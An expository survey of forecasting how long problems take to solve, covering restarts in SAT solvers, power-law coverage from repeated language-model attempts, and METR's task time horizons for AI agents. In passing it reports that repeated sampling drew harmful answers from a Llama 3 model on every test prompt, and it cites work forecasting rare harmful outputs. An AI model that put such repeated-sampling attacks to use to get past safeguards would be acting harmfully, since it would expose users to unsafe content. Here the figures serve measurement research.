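Restarts don't help when run times follow the exponential distribution of blind search, because a run that has already failed for an hour is as likely to finish in the next hour as a new one. They do harm when every run needs a long minimum time. Whether restarts help therefore depends on the solver. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) used 80 years of processor time to study a local search method, which starts with a complete set of values and changes them one at a time. The method's run times looked lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve,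 and the paper proves that restarts help with long-tailed distributions like this. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) examined another local search solver on random 3-SAT near the threshold and found that the Weibull distribution fitted more of the puzzles than the lognormal did. Two such distributions can agree closely on ordinary runs but give very different probabilities for extremely long ones.

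### Forecasts from measured features

Restarts deal with variation between runs. Researchers predict how solving times differ between puzzles with empirical hardness models, such as those that Hutter and colleagues trained on past runs. For SAT, the models used 138 features of each puzzle. Some are simple counts, such as the number of clauses per variable. Others describe the network of variables that share clauses. The most direct ones come from running a solver for two seconds and recording its progress.

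The models predict the logarithm of the running time because times vary over many powers of ten. A random forest was usually the most accurate. It groups puzzles by their features, predicts the average for the training puzzles in each group, and repeats this with many different groupings. The table gives the typical error on new puzzles from the same collections as a factor, so 3 means a prediction three times too high or too low.

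| Solver | Puzzles | Error (log₁₀) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minisat (backtracking) | Software checking | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Minisat | Random | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| Minisat | Mixed competition puzzles | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| SAPS (local search) | Random, with a solution | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| tnm (local search) | Random, with a solution | 0.88 | 7.6 |

On the mixed set, actual times covered almost six powers of ten, so an error of a factor of three is impressive. For random puzzles, predictions from simple counts alone had an error of a factor of 6.6, compared with 2.4 for predictions from a larger set of features that took an average of 23 seconds to compute.

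The researchers stopped any run that reached an hour and recorded its time as one hour. The average recorded time for the random puzzles was 2,497 seconds (about 42 minutes), so many runs must have reached the limit or come close. For a run that was stopped, a prediction of one hour is scored as correct even if the puzzle would have taken much longer to solve.

Part of the error in predicting local search times is probably unavoidable. If a solver's times on one puzzle follow an exponential distribution, even a forecaster who knows that distribution exactly will typically miss the time of a single run by 0.56 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 3.6. That would account for about 70% of the squared error for SAPS. Better features can't remove this part of the error, but predicting the median of many runs instead of the time of a single run would.

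Backtracking solvers are easier to predict on puzzles without a solution, because they have to search the whole tree and can't finish early by luck. For unsolvable 3-SAT formulas, Hutter and colleagues found that Knuth's random probes were very useful for predicting running time.

Rough forecasts are often enough for choosing a solver. SATzilla, a program that predicts how long each of several solvers would take and runs the most promising one, won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions. The simpler models it used then were typically accurate only to within a factor of ten. *GraphBench* (2025) has since made predicting running times and choosing solvers standard test tasks for graph neural networks, which learn directly from the network of variables and clauses rather than from hand-made features.

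### Unfamiliar and larger puzzles

Accurate predictions for new puzzles from a familiar collection are weak evidence that a model will predict well for unfamiliar ones. Cenikj and colleagues' tests on other optimisation problems also suggest this. A random forest averages times from its training data, so a forest trained on runs of at most an hour can never predict more than an hour. Models that fit a formula can predict longer times, but may be wildly inaccurate. On a varied set of whole-number optimisation problems, a few unusual cases gave one of Hutter and colleagues' formula-based models a typical error of 270 million powers of ten.

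Solving times for larger puzzles are especially hard to forecast because they grow so steeply near the threshold. Suppose tests on puzzles with up to 300 variables suggest that the time doubles with every 20 extra variables, but it actually doubles with every 22. The forecast will be about 3.5 times too high at 700 variables and about 550 times too high at 2,300.

Heavy tails, by contrast, only widen the range of a forecast. Repeated runs can reveal them, and restarts make the mean small enough to measure. Differences between puzzles from a familiar collection also widen the range, by a factor of about two to eight for the random puzzles in the table. An unknown backdoor is a more serious limit, because an ordinary-looking puzzle may have a very quick solution that can't be found without searching. If every run so far has failed, neither restarts nor a fitted curve can show whether the first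 success will take another hour or another century.

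## Repeated attempts by language models: predicting how many tries are needed

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can fail at a problem and then solve it on the next attempt. Trying again is a restart, like those that help SAT solvers. It is most useful when a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can check whether an attempt is correct.

If attempts at one problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, as in blind search.

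Coverage, also known as pass@k, is the share of a set of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers can estimate it from any record of at least k attempts per problem. If c of n attempts at a problem succeeded, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The formula doesn't work when k is larger than n, so predicting coverage at 1,000 attempts from a record of ten requires some assumption about p.

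### Coverage over thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage over up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Repeated attempts helped weak models greatly, raising Gemma-2B's coverage of programming-contest problems from 0.02% to 7.1% and Pythia-160M's coverage of MATH, a set of competition problems, from 0.27% to 57%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

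Most of the curves were smooth, and the formula exp(−a·k⁻ᵇ) fitted them fairly well. When coverage is high, the unsolved share is about a·k⁻ᵇ, a power law. The formula fitted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on formal proofs poorly, and no Pythia model solved a single programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

These gains also depended on having a verifier. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues picked one answer by majority vote or with a learned score, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain that majority voting selects the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, further attempts only make the vote more likely to select it.

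### How exponential curves add up to a power law

A power law is surprising here, because the chance of failing at any single problem falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall problem by problem and traced the power law to differences between problems. A few very hard problems stay unsolved long after the model has solved the rest, and they determine the shape of the average. The derivation is short:

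1. Let f(p) be the density of p, which describes how common each value is among the problems. The unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, or ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp.
2. When k is large, almost all the remaining problems have a very small p, and for these (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ.
3. Suppose that f(p) is close to A·pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. The unsolved share is then about ∫ A·pᵇ⁻¹ e⁻ᵏᵖ dp.
4. Substituting u = kp turns this into A·Γ(b)·k⁻ᵇ, where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b.

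Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b requires this density near zero. This explains why some curves fall faster than a power law. Attempts to make one version of Llama 3 give harmful answers succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so there were no extremely hard prompts to produce a power law.

The table compares two sets of problems, each with an average p of 0.3. In the first set, every problem has p = 0.3. In the second, p varies between problems and follows a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with b = 0.3.

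| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if every p is 0.3 | Unsolved if p varies, with b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 38% |
| 100 | practically none | 19% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 9.7% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 4.9% |

With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10). Going from 19% to 9.7% takes 900 more attempts per problem, and the next halving takes 9,000 more.

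This value of b is realistic. Bay and Yearick report the average and spread of p for two Llama 3 models on MATH, and a Beta distribution with the same average and spread has b of about 0.3 for both models. However, the smaller model's unsolved share fell by a factor of 11 between 100 and 10,000 attempts, while b = 0.3 would give a factor of 4. Only two of the 128 problems were still unsolved after 10,000 attempts, so the test set was too small to show much of the tail.

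### An infinite average

A problem takes 1/p attempts on average, so the average over the whole set is ∫ f(p)/p dp. When p is near zero, the integrand is A·pᵇ⁻², so the integral is infinite whenever b is 1 or less. In the table's second set, the model solves half the problems within four attempts, but the average number of attempts is infinite.

If the user gives up on each problem after 100 attempts, the average number of attempts per problem is about 28. With a limit of 10,000 it is about 690, and with a limit of a million about 17,000. Restarts reduced the average for SAT solvers, but they can't do so here because every attempt is already a fresh start and the long waits come from hard problems.

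A real test set is finite, so the average number of attempts needed is finite unless some problem is impossible. But that average may depend almost entirely on one problem. If 99 problems have p = 0.5 and one has p = 1/10,000, the average is 102 attempts, and the hard problem accounts for 98% of the total. There is a 99% chance that 100 attempts at that problem will all fail, just as they would if it were impossible. It takes about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

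The same effect makes later successes more expensive. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) examined a GPT-5 coding agent on 500 software tasks. The agent solved 59.7% with one attempt, 66.1% with up to two, 68.5% with up to three and 70.0% with up to four. If every task had had the same p, four attempts would have solved 97%. Each task solved on the first attempt cost about $0.70, but each additional task solved on the fourth cost $10.14, because most of the tasks remaining by then were hard.

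### Forecasts from small samples

Early forecasters plotted coverage against attempts on logarithmic scales and extended a straight line through the points. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that these points come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent evidence. The true power law may also appear only beyond the range of the data. Some extended lines predicted coverage above 100%.

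Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated the distribution of p and calculated the curve from it. On artificial data, this cut the relative error in the exponent to about a tenth of the straight-line method's. Kazdan and colleagues improved the method by fitting a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures. They also gave each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, since the hardest problems determine coverage at large k.

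A Beta distribution has two parameters, here b and d. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives the exact unsolved share after k attempts as a product:

d/(b + d) × (d + 1)/(b + d + 1) × … × (d + k − 1)/(b + d + k − 1)

Huang's figures for one and two attempts give b as about 0.22 and d as about 0.15. With these parameters, the product gives coverage of 69.2% for three attempts and 71.2% for four, close to the measured 68.5% and 70.0%. All four measurements come from the same runs, so this comparison tests the shape of the curve, not how well it forecasts new data. The same parameters give about 91% for 1,000 attempts, but the data can't confirm this because they include only four attempts per task.

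Kazdan and colleagues tested their forecasts against records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Their predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were more accurate than those of the older methods. In a test with 64 artificial problems and only 256 attempts in total, their typical error in predicting coverage at 1,000 attempts was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for Schaeffer and colleagues' method. That test was favourable to their method because the values of p came from a uniform distribution, which is a special case of the Beta.

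The choice of distribution matters because the counts alone may not determine how many tries are needed. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of a million problems and solves half of them. If every p is 0.5, a few more attempts at each will solve nearly all the problems, but if p is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest, more attempts will solve no others. Trying another million problems once each wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but a second attempt at each of the original problems would.

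Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved a general version of this. With n attempts per problem, the success counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, which usually leaves a range of possible values for coverage beyond n attempts. They calculated that range from Brown and colleagues' records, generously assuming an unlimited supply of similar problems.

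| Model and problems | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range consistent with 16 attempts per problem | Range consistent with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, school word problems | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, programming contests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

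In principle, therefore, 64 attempts were almost enough to determine the result at 1,000. Beta forecasts from the same data were less accurate, overstating the unsolved share by 33% and 43% on the two MATH rows and by 6% on programming. For the school word problems, the forecast was about 200 times too low. One problem in that set had a success rate of 13 in 10,000, while all the others were above 20%. A smooth curve fitted mainly to the easy problems gave almost no weight to the hard one.

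### Tests on newer models

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on each of 290 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32, but the gain from each doubling of the number of runs shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and then 1.5. Extending this pattern suggested a limit below 50%. GPT-5 also solved none of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems in another 100 runs on each.

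This result supports the forecast, but ten problems are too few to confirm a limit, and Epoch AI acknowledges that coverage might keep growing very slowly. Combining all of Epoch AI's runs of different models gave 57% coverage, and Epoch AI guessed that further runs of those models would keep it below 70%. Such a limit applies only to existing models, because a better model has a different p for every problem. Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) gives a best FrontierMath score of 94% by September 2026.

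Newer models also differ in how much they gain from repetition. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-programming tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. On 45 data-science tasks in *CausalDS* (2026), the same model's coverage hardly rose over ten attempts, while two weaker models approached its level. A forecaster therefore can't apply an exponent measured on one kind of task to another kind, even for the same model.

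All these forecasts assume that attempts at the same problem are independent, which seems close to true for fresh attempts by one model. Bay and Yearick tested a small model in five sessions of 256 attempts on each of 500 problems. The correlation between attempts was about 0.40, but almost all of it came from differences between problems. If p is near zero for most problems and high for a few, successes cluster on the same problems even when no attempt affects another. In *CurveShift* (2026), older models solved hard problems on 3.8% of single attempts and only 7.0% within ten, while a simulation with independent attempts predicted 19.6%. The simulation probably failed because it understated how much p varied, rather than because it assumed independence.

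### One unsolved problem

Over a large set of similar problems, prediction errors for individual problems average out. If the table's b = 0.3 distribution is correct and a model makes 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 new problems, the share left unsolved will normally be within two percentage points of 9.7%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies similar reasoning to harmful outputs that are too rare to appear in small tests. Its forecasts depend on future queries resembling past ones.

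Suppose that 100 attempts have failed to solve one problem from this set. The unsolved share halves between 100 and about 1,000 attempts, so another 900 or so attempts have an even chance of solving it. A 90% range for the number of further attempts needed runs from about 19 to about 2.2 million. Each failure is evidence that p is small, so the forecast grows in proportion to the number of failures, unlike in blind search with a known p.

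Even this range can be calculated only if the problem is typical of a set whose distribution of success rates is known. An open research problem doesn't meet this condition, because earlier attempts at it have failed and nobody has measured success rates on a large set of equally hard problems. A given model's p on such a problem may also be exactly zero.

### Attempts that build on earlier work

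A model can also continue an unfinished attempt, criticising and revising its work, instead of starting again. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods, because p then changes as the work proceeds. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, extended the theory to cover them by dividing a proof into finding a strategy and carrying it out. They measured effort in blocks of 200,000 tokens. If a is the chance of finding a workable strategy in each block, and E(m) is the chance of finishing within m blocks, counting the one in which the model found the strategy, then the chance of success within K blocks is

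Σ a(1 − a)ʲ⁻¹ × E(K − j + 1), for j = 1 to K

The table gives three invented cases in which a fresh one-block attempt succeeds 10% of the time.

| Chance of finding a strategy in each block | After finding it, the model finishes | Eight separate attempts of one block | One attempt of eight blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | always in the same block | 57% | 57% |
| 20% | half the time in the same block, otherwise in the next | 57% | 81% |
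| 20% | half the time in the same block, otherwise never | 57% | 42% |

Short attempts alone can't distinguish these cases, so Hasan and colleagues also gave the models a hint of up to 25 words describing a working strategy and recorded how long they took to finish. They used these measurements to forecast longer attempts at 57 olympiad-level problems, with three runs per problem. For Claude Opus 4.8 on eight-block attempts, treating each block as a fresh chance gave a typical error of 7.2 successes out of 171, compared with 2.9 for the two-part model. GPT-5.5 nearly always finished within one block of receiving a hint, and the simpler forecast was slightly better for it (an error of 2.4 against 3.7). The method clearly failed for Muse Spark 1.2 with four attempts of two blocks each, predicting 78.5 successes when the actual number was 93.

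The hints came from known solutions, so nobody could make the same measurement on an unsolved problem. Hasan and colleagues partly avoided this limitation by learning typical finishing times from 38 problems and applying them to another 19. For Opus, this forecast had an error of 5.0 successes on four-block attempts, compared with 6.2 for a forecast that ignored finishing times and 3.4 for one that used hints for the 19 problems themselves. The method still requires a set of similar problems that have already been solved.

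Evolutionary program search software, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keeps the highest-scoring programs found so far and uses a language model to propose changes to them. An example from Epoch AI shows how many attempts this could save. Suppose a solution needs ten correct steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Independent attempts would take 1,024 tries on average. If a score confirms each correct step and the software keeps it, each step takes two tries on average and the whole solution takes 20. If the score stays at zero until all ten steps are right, as on the bit-string problem Needle, the software can't tell which partial solutions to keep, so it saves no attempts. A record of failed first attempts looks the same in both cases, so predicting the number of tries requires knowing how the score changes with partial progress.

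## Software agents: predicting success from how long people take

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works on a task over many steps. A mistake at one step can ruin later ones, so a step-by-step forecast would need a model of the whole task. METR, a research non-profit, predicts success much more simply, from how long a skilled person takes to do the same task.

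Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, which covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. Pay experts to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Successes after one hour and four hours, for example, give a task length of two hours.
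2. Run the agent six times on each task, and let a program score each run as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a logistic curve, log[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t, where p is the chance of success and t is the task length.
4. Find the length at which p is one half. This is the agent's 50% time horizon.

On this curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. If an agent succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks and its odds halve with each doubling, it succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

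METR describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty. It is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on them. An agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in half an hour, or work on it all day and fail.

The table gives some of METR's estimates from January 2026, with their 95% ranges. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher.

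| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards and about every 131 days from 2023. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

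### Constant or declining failure rates

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation for why success falls with length. In his model, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is the same however far it has already got. (These are minutes of human working time too.) If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

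2^(−t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them usually means failing the whole task because agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

The model also predicts horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

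The constant-hazard model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Under a constant hazard, each doubling of task length squares the success rate, which gives 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the rate with each doubling instead, so the discrepancy is far larger than he stated.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve has an extra number, the shape k, and can be written as

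2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises during a task when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.37, people's predicted chance of success on 12-hour tasks is 22%, which fits the results Ord had found puzzling.

Two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that Hamilton was probably right. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

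The table compares three curves for an agent with a four-hour horizon. The logistic curve is the one from the earlier example, in which the odds of success halve each time the task takes people twice as long.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Longest task with 80% success | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 60 minutes |
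| Longest task with 50% success | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

A manager who wants to hand over two-day jobs and can check the results would be far more optimistic with either of the last two curves than with a constant hazard. Someone who needs 99% reliability would be more pessimistic with the Weibull curve than with the others.

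The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve fitted better for another seven. The curves are nearly the same where most of the data lie, but in Ord's comparison the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic one. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart on very easy tasks would require more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has 228. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

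### What happens within a task

Hamilton and Ord read a k below 1 as a sign that agents become safer from failure as they progress. That doesn't follow, because an average over easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success is 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. Someone who extended the first figure with a constant hazard would expect 28% and 0.6%. The hazard seems to fall because the long tasks that the agent completes are almost all of the easier kind. (Mixtures of easy and hard problems also produce the power laws in repeated attempts.)

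Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the data scientist Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved that, under a standard model in which tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 can come from tasks whose hazards fall, stay constant or rise. More data of the same kind can't separate these cases, because they all give exactly the same curve.

Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is constant in every task, two runs of a two-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of an equally tricky four-hour task succeeds. If the hazard rises within tasks, the two runs will both succeed more often than that.

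In METR's data, repeated runs on the same task often have the same outcome. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When Zhao applied the test, none of the main analyses gave evidence of a falling hazard. The basic analysis suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models in the January 2026 data. But when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, the evidence was too weak to reject a constant hazard for any of the ten.

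Even this test assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a similar assumption using simple arithmetic. A model received a starting number and a list of multiply-and-add instructions, and had to report the result of each one. Zhao ran each of 100 problems eight times with 24 instructions and eight times with 24 more added to the end.

Qwen3-8B got the first 24 results right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version and in 573 of 800 on the long one, although those steps were identical. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the list grew from 48 to 96 instructions. In both models, at least about half of the effect came from the longer list in the prompt. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a separate problem with the correct starting number, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task.

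The problems were artificial and involved no tools, so the effect may be a different size in software work. But the experiment shows that a model can do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. A forecaster who knows only an agent's success rates on whole tasks can't tell whether it fails because errors accumulate or because a longer task makes the same steps harder. The difference matters when deciding whether to split a job into parts and check each one.

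### Tasks of the same length

Task length is not enough to predict an agent's success, which also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for code that serves models to users (also reported in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

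If all the tasks in both groups took people three hours, a constant hazard would give the agents a half-life of 8.8 hours for monitoring and 1.5 hours for the serving code, a ratio of about six. With k = 0.6 the two horizons would differ by a factor of 19, so in either case no single horizon describes both kinds of work.

The same report shows that the estimated pace of improvement also depends on the curve. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. With a constant hazard, the horizon became 1.9 times as long over that period; with k = 0.6, it became 2.9 times as long. Both calculations assume that researchers gave the agents similar work in both months.

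Forecasts based on horizons from METR's tasks would have been far too high for OpenAI's work. An agent with a 12-hour horizon should succeed on 74% to 84% of three-hour tasks, depending on the curve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. For models of matching ability, METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-based values for recent models from a general index of benchmark scores, so the extrapolation may explain part of the gap.

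Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Given the 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours, making a task fifteen times as long would lower success by only 34 percentage points, so length seems to be a rather weak predictor there. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. That would also flatten the curve, because impossible tasks fail whatever their length.

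METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people, so METR doesn't claim that its horizons apply to all work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when the work was scored automatically. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several powers of ten.

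Even within METR's own tasks, difficulty for AI systems does not rise evenly with the time people take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's method.

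### How few long tasks there are

The estimates for the best models depend on a few tasks. METR's January 2026 set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Experts estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated 29% of the task lengths in the whole set.

Changing the tasks can also change the results a lot. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance. Under the new setup, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days under the old one.

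ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect the trend. If all the times were wrong by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because multiplying every task length by the same number also multiplies every horizon by that number, which doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate would change if METR had tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this in the analysis.

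METR largely agrees with the criticism about long tasks. It publishes wide ranges, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says it must build much longer tasks as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The human times for the very long tasks are still estimates.

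Forecasts of the trend are hard to check, as Cotra's experience shows. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too low. But the measured range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show whether progress had sped up. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would have grown from 5.3 hours to about 8 in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 8 hours is well within that range.

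In the same post, Cotra guessed that the true horizon on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, and wondered whether the concept still works at that length. A team can finish several weeks of work sooner by dividing it up, but can hardly speed up a one-hour debugging job that way. The human time for a long task therefore depends on how many people share it.

### How long agents actually run

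According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and look up less information. METR doesn't publish exact running times because these vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it.

A run can also be much longer than the task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes with any outside effect, one of which was sending a message to the wrong person. A long run may therefore reflect mistakes rather than a demanding task.

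Even without tools, effort doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of steps. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote 144 tokens per step on the 24-step problems and 195 per step on the 48-step ones, so doubling the steps took 2.7 times as many tokens. When the steps were independent sums, doubling them took only 1.8 times as many tokens.

Companies mostly report total running time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August its research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. Because researchers often run several agents at once, the total doesn't show how long one task takes. People also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the clock time for those tasks includes time spent waiting for a person.

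To turn a horizon into a solving time, a forecaster needs the length of a run and the chance of success on the particular task. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon, each run on a two-hour task takes it 24 minutes whether it succeeds or fails, and a verifier checks each result. If every such task had a 50% chance of success, the agent would need two runs on average, or 48 minutes. If its results instead resembled GPT-5's, it would be certain to succeed on a third of the tasks, have a 50% chance on another third and have no chance on the rest. It would then need 24 minutes for the first group and an average of 48 minutes for the second, and it would never solve the third. All three groups have the same human time, so a forecaster can't tell from the horizon which forecast applies to a particular task.

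An agent that tried to estimate its own running time would face the same problem, and it would also have to predict its mistakes, which can lengthen a run. Records of its earlier runs should help on familiar tasks, as they do for logic-puzzle solvers. To test this fairly, researchers would have to ask for the estimate before the agent starts and count failed runs as well as successful ones.

METR's method also requires knowing how long each task takes a person. Nobody can measure this for work that no one has finished, such as an open mathematical problem, and an expert's estimate would itself be a prediction of solving time.

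## Open problems in mathematics: what theory could have said before 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they always have solutions in a generalised sense. But nobody could show whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly stays smooth or can develop a singularity, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

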